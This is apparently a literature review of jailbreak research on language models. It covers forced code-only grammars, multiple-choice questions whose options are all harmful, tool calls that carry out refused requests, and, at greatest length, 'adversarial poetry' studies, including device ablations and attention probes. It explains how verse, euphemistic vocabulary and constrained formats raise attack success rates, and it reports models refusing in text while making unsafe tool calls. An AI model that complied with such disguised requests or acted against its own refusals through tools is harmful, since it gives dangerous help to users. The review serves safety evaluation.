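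Zhang, Lu and Li attribute the results to a lack of safety training for situations where a model can write only code. They treat the grammar as removing refusal, but it removes only ordinary refusals in prose. Standard Python allows comments, and a valid program can do nothing. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded with a placeholder that has no effect when it runs, which amounts to declining in code, though neither had an option labelled "declined". When the researchers changed the grammar to forbid the placeholder, GPT-5's ASR on RMCBench rose from 55% to 70%, so part of its apparent safety under the first grammar depended on the placeholder.

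The same researchers further trained three of the models to prefer refusals in prose over harmful code. With normal decoding, this cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average ASR from 28% to 5%. Under the grammar, its ASR fell only from 83% to 77%, as one would expect if the model had become more inclined to refuse but could not write the refusals it had learned. But the same training cut Qwen2.5-7B's ASR under the grammar from 84% to 46%. Evidently, learning to refuse in prose can change the code that at least some models write.

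### Questions whose options are all harmful

A multiple-choice question limits the answer only by convention. The model can always write a refusal instead of picking an option, so these questions test whether it does.

For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Each question had four harmful options and no option to decline. The researchers tested 14 models on seven versions of the questions, starting with the open-ended question alone. Later versions added the options, asked the model to pick one and explain why, and finally asked for detailed steps. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and people settled the cases where its labels disagreed.

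The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in English for six of the models. The last column gives the rate when a refusal is included as a fifth option.

| Model | Open-ended question | Pick an option and explain | Same, with a refusal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
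| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 refused nearly all of these requests when they were asked as open questions, and again when the list of answers included a refusal. Without that option it almost never refused, behaving as if it had to choose from the list even though no software forced it to. The refusal option, the fifth on the list, works like the "declined" value in the soup schema. The results with it show that the model could decline the same request in almost the same format.

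The fifth option might also have worked by reminding the models that they could refuse, since a system prompt about safety lowered GPT-4o's ASR to the same 1.3% without any change to the options. The new option did little for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose it for only 2% of the questions and refused in its own words for another 33%. But Llama could learn to refuse such questions, since a small fine-tuning trial removed the weakness on new ones.

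The content of the options also matters. When the researchers removed the options but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its ASR in Chinese fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. Defending a harmful plan someone else wrote contributes less than inventing one, but the answers often went beyond endorsement. On a stricter measure, which counted only answers with concrete steps or other information that would make the harm substantially easier, the average across models rose from 5.0% to 51.7% in English.

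Chen, Wu and colleagues also kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones. On the four models they tested, the stricter success rate fell to 2% or less. They conclude that a general habit of completing multiple-choice tasks cannot by itself explain the results. This conclusion seems too strong, because the models still usually picked an option. A model that picks something from any list would also give harmful answers when the options are harmful and harmless ones when they are not.

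There is better evidence that the models remained sensitive to harm. When the question also asked for the specific process, Qwen3-Max's ASR in Chinese fell from 65.7% to 20.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 78.0% to 6.0%. In English the ASR fell less, to 50.0% and 49.7% respectively. If the multiple-choice format simply switched refusal off, requests for more detail would probably raise the ASR.

The low figures for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not hold for questions written by other models. On Chinese questions that GPT-5 had written, both models gave harmful answers to about 5% of the open-ended versions. When they had to pick an option and explain it, the rates rose to 82.7% for GPT-5 and 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. These questions may be more borderline, and the researchers did not apply their stricter measure to them, so it is unclear how dangerous the answers were.

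Step-by-step reasoning before the answer helped little. Chen, Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without it. When the model had to pick an option and explain, reasoning lowered the ASR from 96.0% to 86.7% in Chinese but made almost no difference in English (97.7% without it, 98.3% with it). When the English prompt merely labelled the question as multiple choice, reasoning raised the ASR from 63.7% to 95.0%. The model may have used the extra reasoning to work out the best option rather than to decide whether to answer, but we can't tell from the ASRs alone.

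### Whether refusals carry over to tool calls

Assistants increasingly act as agents, which use tools such as databases and payment systems. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured output that names the tool and fills in its settings, and software then carries out the call. A developer can force the model to make a call, but usually the model can reply in text instead, so it can still refuse.

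Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law and compared a chat version of each with versions for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden actions, such as acting without a required approval. The table shows the results for five open models with no added pressure in the prompt.

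| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat were a weak guide to what it would do with tools. The table's figures imply that it made unsafe calls for about 62% of the requests it had not refused in chat and 52% of those it had. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures are about 48% and 23%, so its refusals carried over better to tool use. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it rarely used tools and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

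The chat and tool versions differed in wording and task as well as in the presence of tools, because the tool prompts named specific tools to use and the chat prompts mentioned none. With explicit safety reminders in the system prompt, Gemma's rate of unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat fell from 25% to 3%, and Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

A model can also refuse a request in text while carrying it out through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools for handling sensitive records. All six sometimes did this with forbidden calls. When the system prompt told them to check whether each action was authorised, it still happened in 219 of the roughly 4,500 attack runs planned with that prompt.

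Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the final reply, after all the calls had ended. Some models may have fetched the records and then declined to repeat them. In that case, the model would have refused too late rather than made two contradictory decisions at once. This would still be a safety failure if the call itself did harm.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, looked more closely at the decision to call a tool. They gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, against 95% to 100% when asked only to summarise the same page. The models evidently held back to some degree on harmful requests, but they also wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they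 made for them.

The models' tool calls also depended on what the user wanted done. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 points on average, and replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. But a model that made no call had not always refused. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful answers from memory to about 65% of the rest, so a test that checked only its tool calls would have rated it as very safe.

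In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), measurements inside the models suggest that, when tools are present, models keep much of their information about whether a request is harmful but refuse at a different threshold. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones and that earlier work had linked to refusal. Activity along this direction was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five, weaker activity predicted unsafe calls. Restoring it to its chat level eliminated 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases the model made no call instead of a safer one, so the signal seems to have more influence on whether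 a model acts than on how it acts.

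## Harmful requests written as verse

A request written as verse leaves the model free to refuse in any words, whereas a schema or a list of options limits what it can answer. Verse is therefore a useful test of whether changing only the request is enough to stop a model from refusing. Wei and colleagues' early "poems" attack did not test this, because it left the harmful request in prose.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one group, Icaro Lab, which has ties to Sapienza University of Rome and the company DexAI. In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues at the lab published *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026. "Single-turn" means the whole attack fits in one message. The researchers tested 25 models from nine developers, first with 20 poems of their own and then with 1,200 that a language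 model had written.

### Twenty hand-written poems

Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, says in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that he and his colleagues wrote the first set of poems themselves, with their own "limited literary ability". The poems are in English and Italian, and each one describes a short scene in metaphors and ends with a single explicit instruction. The researchers kept the poems private but published a harmless imitation, which the security writer Schneier reprints in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. The imitation describes a baker's oven and then asks how to make a layered cake.

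The real poems were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, or AI systems that escape human control. The published percentages are consistent with one scored answer from each model to each poem, or 500 answers in total. Of these, 310 were unsafe, an average attack success rate (ASR) of 62%.

The models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems and GPT-5 nano to none. Fifteen of the 25 models had an ASR of at least 70%, while GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 were at 10% or below. By subject, the average ASR was 78% for poems about cyberattacks, 68% for loss of control, 53% for weapons and 44% for manipulation.

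These figures don't show how much the verse contributed. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) describes the same 20 requests in prose as "readily refused", but its tables give no ASR for them.

In a later experiment from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave 20 pairs of poems and prose requests to Qwen3-14B, an open model, and labelled the answers by hand. The model gave unsafe answers to seven of the poems and six of the prose requests. The poems cover the same four subjects as the original 20, but may not be the same poems. Twenty pairs on one model are too few to rule out even a 30-point effect from verse. But if the 25 models would also have given unsafe answers to about 30% of the requests in prose, verse would account for only about half of the 62%.

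The poems may also work better than a typical attempt. The results table calls them the "top 20", which could mean that the researchers chose them from a larger set. If they chose by success rate, the 62% reflects the best of many tries, as in attacks that keep the best of 50 rewordings.

### The same 1,200 requests in prose and in verse

The second experiment does have a prose baseline. Bisconti and colleagues used the 1,200 requests in AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 requests for each of 12 hazards. Half of the requests read as if they came from someone with relevant skills, and half as if they came from a novice. A language model turned each request into a poem, using the same instruction each time. The researchers tested the models on both versions, so each poem can be compared with its prose original.

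The average ASR rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The table breaks this down by developer.

| Developer | Models | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.90% | 72.04% | 62 |
| Google | 3 | 8.86% | 65.76% | 57 |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.32% | 62.20% | 56 |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.89% | 70.65% | 49 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.05% | 52.20% | 46 |
| Meta | 2 | 8.32% | 46.51% | 38 |
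| xAI | 2 | 11.88% | 34.99% | 23 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.76% | 8.71% | 7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.11% | 5.24% | 3 |
| All models | 25 | 8.08% | 43.07% | 35 |

A low attack success rate (ASR) in prose did not guarantee a low one in verse, so testing only in prose would have shown little difference between Qwen3-Max and the Claude models. Qwen3-Max's ASR was 2.93% in prose, close to theirs, but 55.44% in verse, compared with 5.45% for Claude Opus 4.1.

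OpenAI's models differed widely. Most of the company's average comes from gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download, which had an ASR of 23.26% in verse. The three GPT-5 models averaged less than 4%.

Closed models, which only their developers can run, seem to have resisted the hand-written poems better than models that anyone can download. The average ASR on those poems, calculated from Bisconti and colleagues' table, is about 49% for the closed models and 76% for the open ones, although the researchers say that closed models had no systematic advantage. Closed models are still not safe as a group, since Google's three Gemini models averaged 88%.

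The next table gives the results by hazard.

| Hazard | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.07% | 52.78% | 45 |
| Non-violent crimes | 10.75% | 50.10% | 39 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.81% | 45.13% | 38 |
| Violent crimes | 9.01% | 46.61% | 38 |
| Intellectual property | 7.91% | 44.15% | 36 |
| Defamation | 12.36% | 48.41% | 36 |
| Specialized advice | 5.13% | 40.43% | 35 |
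| Sex-related crimes | 5.15% | 40.06% | 35 |
| Hate | 5.36% | 39.66% | 34 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 6.27% | 36.98% | 31 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.34% | 36.83% | 28 |
| Sexual content | 11.90% | 36.54% | 25 |

In verse, the attack success rate (ASR) varies between 37% and 53% across hazards but between 5% and 72% across developers. Whether a poem works therefore depends much more on who trained the model than on what the poem asks for. The ASR rose from prose to verse in every hazard category, which supports the researchers' view that the weakness is not specific to one kind of harm. Sexual content had the second-highest ASR in prose and the lowest in verse, although the researchers also say that the relative sensitivity of the hazards stays stable.

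### Where "up to 18 times" comes from

The study's best-known claim is that verse raised the ASR up to 18 times, a figure that Queiroz and Sorokoletova and colleagues both repeat. It is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{ASR in verse}}{\text{ASR in prose}}$$

for the most extreme of the 25 models, Qwen3-Max, whose ASRs give 55.44/2.93 = 18.9. For the overall averages, *R* is 5.3.

Such a ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Because ASR can't exceed 100%, *R* can reach 34 for a model that starts at 2.93% but only 4.4 for one that starts at 22.92%, as Mistral's Magistral Medium did. Verse raised Magistral's ASR to 77.19%, a ratio of 3.4, and gpt-oss-120b's from 0.82% to 8.94%, a ratio of 10.9. By ratio, gpt-oss-120b looks three times as vulnerable as Magistral, although Magistral gave unsafe answers to more than eight times as many poems. The rise in percentage points better reflects how many more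 requests succeed.

Queiroz writes that no surface attack had shown a jump of this size before, but large ratios are easy to get when the baseline is low. For example, multiple-choice questions with only harmful options raised DeepSeek-V3.2's attack success rate from 1.3% to 96.7%, about 74 times the baseline.

Bisconti and colleagues compare the effect of verse with that of MLCommons's own jailbreak versions of its requests. They write that these jailbreaks raised the attack success rate from about 10% to 20%, but their table shows a rise from 20.11% to 39.93%. Verse raised the rate more, from a lower baseline, and ended at about the same level, 43%. MLCommons also labelled answers by a different method, so the comparison is weak evidence that verse works better than specialised jailbreaks.

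### Three judge models and a human check

In the original study, an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three open language models labelled it unsafe. People also labelled a sample drawn from different parts of the results and corrected inconsistencies. Sorokoletova and colleagues' later work used a panel of the same design, with gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 as the judges.

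A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three judges wrongly labels 10% of safe answers as unsafe. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong together on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of safe answers. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong on 10%. Language models trained on similar text may well make some of the same mistakes.

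The definition of "unsafe" was also broad. It covered instructions, technical details, workarounds and any other compliant engagement with a harmful request. An answer that goes along with the poem's request without revealing anything useful could therefore count as a successful attack.

Bisconti and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound because they labelled conservatively. As evidence, they point out that their attack success rate for prose prompts is below the rate MLCommons reports. But they also say that the two labelling methods may not be equivalent, and they cite research showing that judge models tend to overcount unsafe answers, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

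Queiroz objects that language models both wrote the poems and judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 did both jobs for Sorokoletova and colleagues, and it is one of the 25 models that Bisconti and colleagues tested. This overlap would distort the gap between prose and verse only if the judges treated answers to poems differently from answers to prose. If they missed harm that a poem had disguised, for example, the ASR in verse would be too low. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sorokoletova and colleagues had people check all the labels for Qwen3-14B, and its ASR still rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse.

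### How universal the attack is

Verse raised the ASR of 24 of the 25 models in the second experiment, so "universal" is nearly right if it means that models in general become less safe. But verse does not reliably get past every model. GPT-5 nano's ASR rose only from 0.82% to 1.47%, or from about 10 successful requests in prose to 18 in verse. Even the two most successful hand-written poems worked on only 21 of the 25 models, and the least successful worked on six.

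Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when requests were written in verse. Its ASR fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 successful requests to 7. A few labelling mistakes could noticeably change numbers this small, but the results give no sign that verse weakened this model's refusals on the machine-written poems.

Some of the more resistant models did much worse on the hand-written poems. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 5.45% of the machine-written poems and 35% of the hand-written ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 8.94% and 50%. Pierucci told DW that people are apparently still better at writing poetry. That may explain the difference, but the two sets also contain different requests, and the hand-written set has no prose baseline. Whatever the reason, Anthropic's average of 5.24% is not a general measure of how well its models resist verse.

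The study's text reports attack success rates of 45% to 55% for the Claude models on the hand-written poems, but its table shows 10% to 45%. In the table, 55% is the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that were safe, and the researchers may have copied that figure by mistake.

### Whether only the style changed

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that "stylistic variation alone" can get past safety training. This conclusion requires the poems to differ from the prose requests only in style, but the way they made the poems casts doubt on that.

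In 2026, Sorokoletova and colleagues published the instruction they had used to turn the AILuminate requests into 1,200 poems, apparently the same conversion as in the original study. Besides writing verse, the rewriting model had to disguise the request, make the poem a request for practical help with the harm, and specify something about the form of the answer.

Asking for practical help in the poem can change the content of the request. If a customer writes "Tell me about the secret house soup" in prose, the restaurant's assistant can reply that the soup is popular and has been on the menu for years. A poem that asks for the ingredients and the steps seeks information that the prose did not clearly request. A safe answer to the prose and an unsafe answer to the poem would then be answers to different questions. This might make the effect of verse look larger than it is, particularly since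 the judges counted instructions as unsafe. It might also hide some of the effect, because a more explicit request for help should be easier to recognise as harmful. Making the same change to the prose requests, without turning them into verse, would show which is the case.

Disguising the subject of a request is separate from writing the request as verse. A poem about soup can name the soup in every line, or it can describe a golden lake in an iron valley. In Chen and colleagues' tests with malicious software, removing alarming words from ordinary prose requests reduced refusals. Replacing such words with metaphors in a poem may have the same effect, and Sorokoletova and colleagues' tests of individual poetic devices suggest that vocabulary matters.

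The poems in that work were also, on average, 3.3 times as long as the prose requests. If models refuse less often when harmful words make up a smaller part of a prompt, the poems' length could explain some of the rise.

Queiroz makes the related criticism that the study treats "poetry" as a single property and doesn't vary metre, rhyme or figures of speech separately, so the poems may have worked because they were verse or simply because their language was unusual and complex. He suggests testing experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce, which is at least as strange as most poems but has no lines or metre. If such prose worked as well as verse, the poetic form would not be essential. Queiroz thinks it might work even better, because a model can recognise a poem more easily, but he reports no experiment.

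He also complains that the study lacks results by model and by risk category. The tables in the revised version include both.

### Whether smaller models refuse more

Bisconti and colleagues report that smaller models refused more often than larger ones from the same developer. Their main example is GPT-5. On the hand-written poems, the attack success rate was 0% for nano, 5% for mini and 10% for the full model. The gap between nano and the full model is two poems out of 20, but the order was the same on the machine-written poems. The researchers say the Claude and Grok families follow similar trends.

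The table compares models within each family. Companies rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so the table lists those from lightest to most powerful according to the companies' marketing.

| Models, lighter to larger | ASR, hand-written poems | ASR, machine-written poems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, mini, full | 0%, 5%, 10% | 1.5%, 3.7%, 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 | 10%, 45%, 35% | 0.6%, 9.7%, 5.5% |
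| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 75%, 90%, 100% | 64.8%, 65.8%, 66.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, Large | 80%, 85% | 65.5%, 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Max | 70%, 90% | 69.1%, 55.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 70%, 70% | 49.6%, 43.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4 | 45%, 35% | 35.6%, 34.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | 65%, 50% | 23.3%, 8.9% |

Only the GPT-5, Gemini and Mistral families follow the pattern the researchers describe on both sets of poems, and Gemini's differences on the machine-written poems are tiny. Grok shows the opposite pattern, as does gpt-oss, whose larger model was clearly safer in both tests. The gpt-oss model names give their sizes in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

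Qwen's models provide some further evidence for the pattern. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B had similar ASRs in prose, at 10.4% and 9.7%, but in verse the ASR was 46.9% for the smaller model and 69.1% for the larger. These figures come from separate studies, and Sorokoletova and colleagues switched off the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning and fixed the length of its answers.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some smaller models have lower ASRs. These models may be worse at interpreting metaphors and so miss the harmful request, or they may refuse unusual input by default. If the first explanation is right, the model is safe only because it can't understand the poem, and a more capable successor might lose that protection. If the second is right, the model is being cautious, but it would probably refuse many harmless poems as well.

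The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish refusals from misunderstandings, because it counts every answer that isn't unsafe as a success for the model. One of the study's examples of a safe answer discusses the poem as a metaphor and offers harmless generalities instead of refusing. The same problem arose with CodeAttack, where weaker models misread the request and so had lower ASRs. To tell the two apart, researchers could count refusals and misunderstandings separately, ask each model to restate the poem in prose, and test harmless poems of similar difficulty.

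Model size may also matter less than training. The gap between developers is much larger than most gaps between models in the same family, and developers may give their small and large models different safety training.

### Replication, other languages and newer models

Sorokoletova and colleagues found the same effect in a model outside the original 25, which gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 requests in prose and 563 of 1,200 in verse. But they used the same benchmark and work in the lab that ran the original study, so their results don't show whether other researchers would see the effect with their own poems. Searches of research preprints found no independent replication.

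Other groups cannot rerun the original test because the lab has not released its poems, citing security. Schneier thinks the researchers should release their data. A reader who commented on his article says most of the researchers have links to DexAI, which sells services related to ethical AI. A commercial interest makes an outside check more valuable, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

The original poems are in English and Italian, and the published tables don't separate the two. Queiroz proposes extending the work to Portuguese, where he thinks models might be more vulnerable because the language has flexible word order and varied poetic traditions, including Brazilian forms such as *repente*, which singers improvise. He would vary the metre and the position of stresses, although even counting syllables is difficult because readers can scan the same Portuguese line as nine syllables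 or ten. His paper doesn't test the idea, and Portuguese verse could instead be less effective if models understand it less well.

The searches found no tests of verse in other languages. The closest evidence is about prose. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 18 models, 63.3% of harmful Bengali requests in a formal journalistic style got fully or partly unsafe answers, compared with 45.8% of those in a colloquial style.

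The searches also found no tests of verse on models released in 2026. Developers have had time to add poems to their safety training since the study appeared, but no one has publicly measured whether doing so has helped.

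## Which features of a poem weaken refusal

A poem differs from a plain request in its sound, line breaks, word order, vocabulary and imagery, and any of these could weaken refusal. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of these features. To separate them, Sorokoletova and colleagues broke poems into parts and tested the parts on Qwen3-14B. They chose it because it was the largest open model their computing budget allowed, and they tested no other.

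### Removing and adding one device at a time

Their method was ablation, which means removing one part of something to see whether the result changes. They used 30 matched pairs, each a harmful request in prose and in verse. They sorted poetic devices into three levels, following the literary theorist Yury Lotman:

- Language covers repeated sounds such as alliteration, the choice of vocabulary, and syntax such as inverted word order.
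- Structure covers rhyme, metre and stanzas.
- Meaning covers imagery and figurative language, for example a passage of maritime metaphors.

The researchers removed each poetic device from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose requests that had drawn safe ones. They did the same with combinations of devices. They counted a device as a cause only if changing it consistently changed whether the answer was labeled safe or unsafe.

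No single poetic device passed that test. Changing one device altered about 16% of the labels on average, in both directions. Removing rhyme made 5 of 30 poems safe, and adding it made 7 of 30 prose requests unsafe. With only 30 poems, the true rate for removing rhyme could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%.

A prompt may need only a little verse to get past a refusal. One poem about a cyberattack still got a harmful answer after the researchers removed several metrical devices and left little more than a metaphor. The model answered safely only when nearly all the poetic devices were gone.

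Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that irregularities of style add up until the model stops refusing. The 16% figure is compatible with this. If removing each of seven devices independently made 16% of the poems safe, removing all seven would make about 70% of them safe (1 − 0.84⁷). But the effects may not be independent. The published results don't show which poems changed, and if the same five became safe whichever device the researchers removed, removing all seven might change only those five.

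Some of the label changes may also come from the editing itself rather than the loss of a poetic device. Every poem in the removal test started with an unsafe label, so any edit that changed the label of a borderline case could only change it to safe, which would look like an effect of removing the device. Borderline cases are common in at least one other model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the label changed at least once for 32% of 876 harmful prompts when Llama 3.1 8B was run under 20 settings that differed only in the randomness of its output. Sorokoletova and colleagues had the model always choose the most probable token, which removes that source of variation but not the effect of small edits. Rewording the poems while keeping every device intact would be a useful control. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses paraphrases of this kind to test how easily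 a model switches between answering and refusing.

### The words that rhyme replaced

Sorokoletova and colleagues examined the seven prose requests that became unsafe when they added rhyme. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced explicit harmful words with synonyms, and they attribute all seven changes to the new words rather than to the rhyme itself.

The restaurant example shows why the two are easy to confuse. A customer could ask for the soup recipe in four ways:

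| | Explicit words | Explicit words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Please give me the secret soup recipe. | Please tell me what sinks in the golden pool. |
| Verse | Good cook, before the evening bell, / the secret recipe please tell. | Good cook, before the day grows cool, / what sinks beneath your golden pool? |

The plain request in the top left and the poem in the bottom right differ in both verse and vocabulary, so if the assistant refuses the request and answers the poem, either difference could be the reason. If verse is responsible, the assistant should also answer the rhyme that names the secret recipe. If vocabulary is responsible, it should refuse that rhyme and answer the prose question about the golden pool.

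Sorokoletova and colleagues ran a similar test. They moved the explicit terms from the prose requests into the matching poems. This changed the labels consistently, whereas substituting moderately neutral terms did not. The model apparently refused the poems once they contained the explicit terms and answered the prose once it didn't. This is the best evidence that much of the effect of verse comes from its vocabulary. But they give no counts for the test, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from rhyme, metre and other features. They also don't say how many of the 23 prose requests that stayed safe after they added rhyme had also lost their explicit terms.

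Adding or removing a purely figurative passage in the cyberattack poem did not change the label, which also fits the vocabulary explanation. A metaphor may matter only when it replaces the word that names the harm.

Experiments with prose also suggest that less explicit wording weakens refusal. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) replaced the openly negative words in requests from two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and tested ten models. For the AdvBench requests, the average attack success rate was 3.86% with the original wording and 87.54% with the new one. For the HarmBench requests, it was 10.55% before the change and 79.10% after it. The rates rose this much even though answers to the reworded requests counted only if they were practical as well as unsafe. However, Golchin and Wetter also changed the setting of the requests, so they did not isolate the effect of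 the words. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of 647 prose requests when they were worded indirectly and 1.9% when they were worded bluntly.

Verse still matters, because poets routinely avoid the plain name of a thing, so turning a request into a poem tends to remove explicit words even if nobody intends it. Sorokoletova and colleagues describe a successful prompt as one that combines an irregular style with softer vocabulary. Explicit words also make the purpose of a request clearer. If a model refuses when those words are restored, it may be reacting to the words themselves, or it may only then have detected the purpose of the request.

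### Telling poems from prose by the model's attention

The second half of the study is about the model's internal workings. Qwen3-14B processes text in 40 layers, each with 40 components called attention heads. Whenever the model produces a token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. The more weight a token gets, the more it contributes to that head's output.

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded these weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. They did this for 1,197 prose requests and 1,200 poems, which produced about 600 gigabytes of data. They then reduced the weights for each prompt to 72 numbers:

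1. For each token in the prompt, they kept only the largest weight from any of the 40 heads in a layer.
2. They divided the 50 output tokens into an early, a middle and a late phase.
3. They divided the 40 layers into four groups with similar attention patterns.
4. They sorted the tokens of the prompt into six kinds: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation, which included line breaks.
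5. They averaged the weights for every combination of phase, layer group and kind of token, which gives 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 averages.

One of the 72 numbers, for example, is the average weight on figurative words in the sixth and seventh layers while the model writes its first 17 tokens.

The researchers then trained probes on these numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict some property of a prompt or answer from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds on examples that it did not see in training, the activity must contain information related to that property. Their main probe multiplies each number *x*ᵢ by a coefficient *w*ᵢ, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

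$$P(\text{poem}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{72}x_{72})}}$$

Training sets the probe's constant and coefficients. The researchers trained the probe on four fifths of the prompts, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. They kept the prose and verse versions of each request in the same fifth, so the probe was never trained on one and tested on the other. They trained two more probes in a similar way, one for prose and one for poems, to predict whether the model's answer was safe. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

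| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Always guessing one label |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 98.5% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer to prose | 67.3% | 50% |
| Safe or unsafe answer to a poem | 65.8% | 53% |

For the prose requests, the researchers used equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, because otherwise a probe could be right 90% of the time by always predicting "safe". Two more flexible classifiers did about as well as the simple one, with 60% to 67% accuracy on safety, so the main probe's simplicity probably doesn't explain its low accuracy.

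Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises poetry, but that this recognition is largely separate from whatever determines whether it answers safely. The numbers that best predicted the format were mostly not the ones that best predicted safety. On this view, poems get past the model for some reason other than being mistaken for ordinary prose.

### Limits of the probes

The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because poems and prose are easy to tell apart without a language model. Poems have line breaks, and those in this study were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests. The researchers averaged the weights so that large groups of tokens would not dominate, but averaging also makes the 72 numbers smaller for longer prompts. If a head gives 60% of its weight to the prompt, the average weight per token is 2% for a prose request of 30 tokens and about 0.6%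 for a poem of 99 tokens. The probe's largest coefficients fit this explanation, because higher average weights on punctuation and function words predicted prose.

A fair test would compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt's length and number of line breaks. Braun (2026), who reviews the research on probes in *Excess Separability*, stresses that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline of this kind. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) told harmful prompts from harmless ones with more than 98% accuracy, but classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases mostly did nearly as well. On new sets of harmful prompts, the probes' accuracy fell below 50%.

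Even a probe that beats such a baseline shows only that the information is present in the model. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) uses artificial tasks to show that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's task doesn't require it. The attention probes therefore can't show that information about poetic form affects whether Qwen3-14B refuses.

The weak results for safety have a different problem. The 72 numbers summarize the first 50 tokens of the answer, and an ordinary refusal would usually have begun by then. Someone reading those tokens could probably tell a refusal from a harmful answer more than two thirds of the time. If so, the summary leaves out much of the relevant information, and the low accuracy is due more to the summary than to the model. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only the strongest head and averaging the rest discards detail.

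They suggest that the decision about safety depends more on the parts of the network that transform the attention heads' output and carry it from layer to layer, though they did not examine those parts. The suggestion is plausible because other work has found separate signals for harm and refusal inside models, as *HARC* (2026) reports. But as Braun's review points out, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

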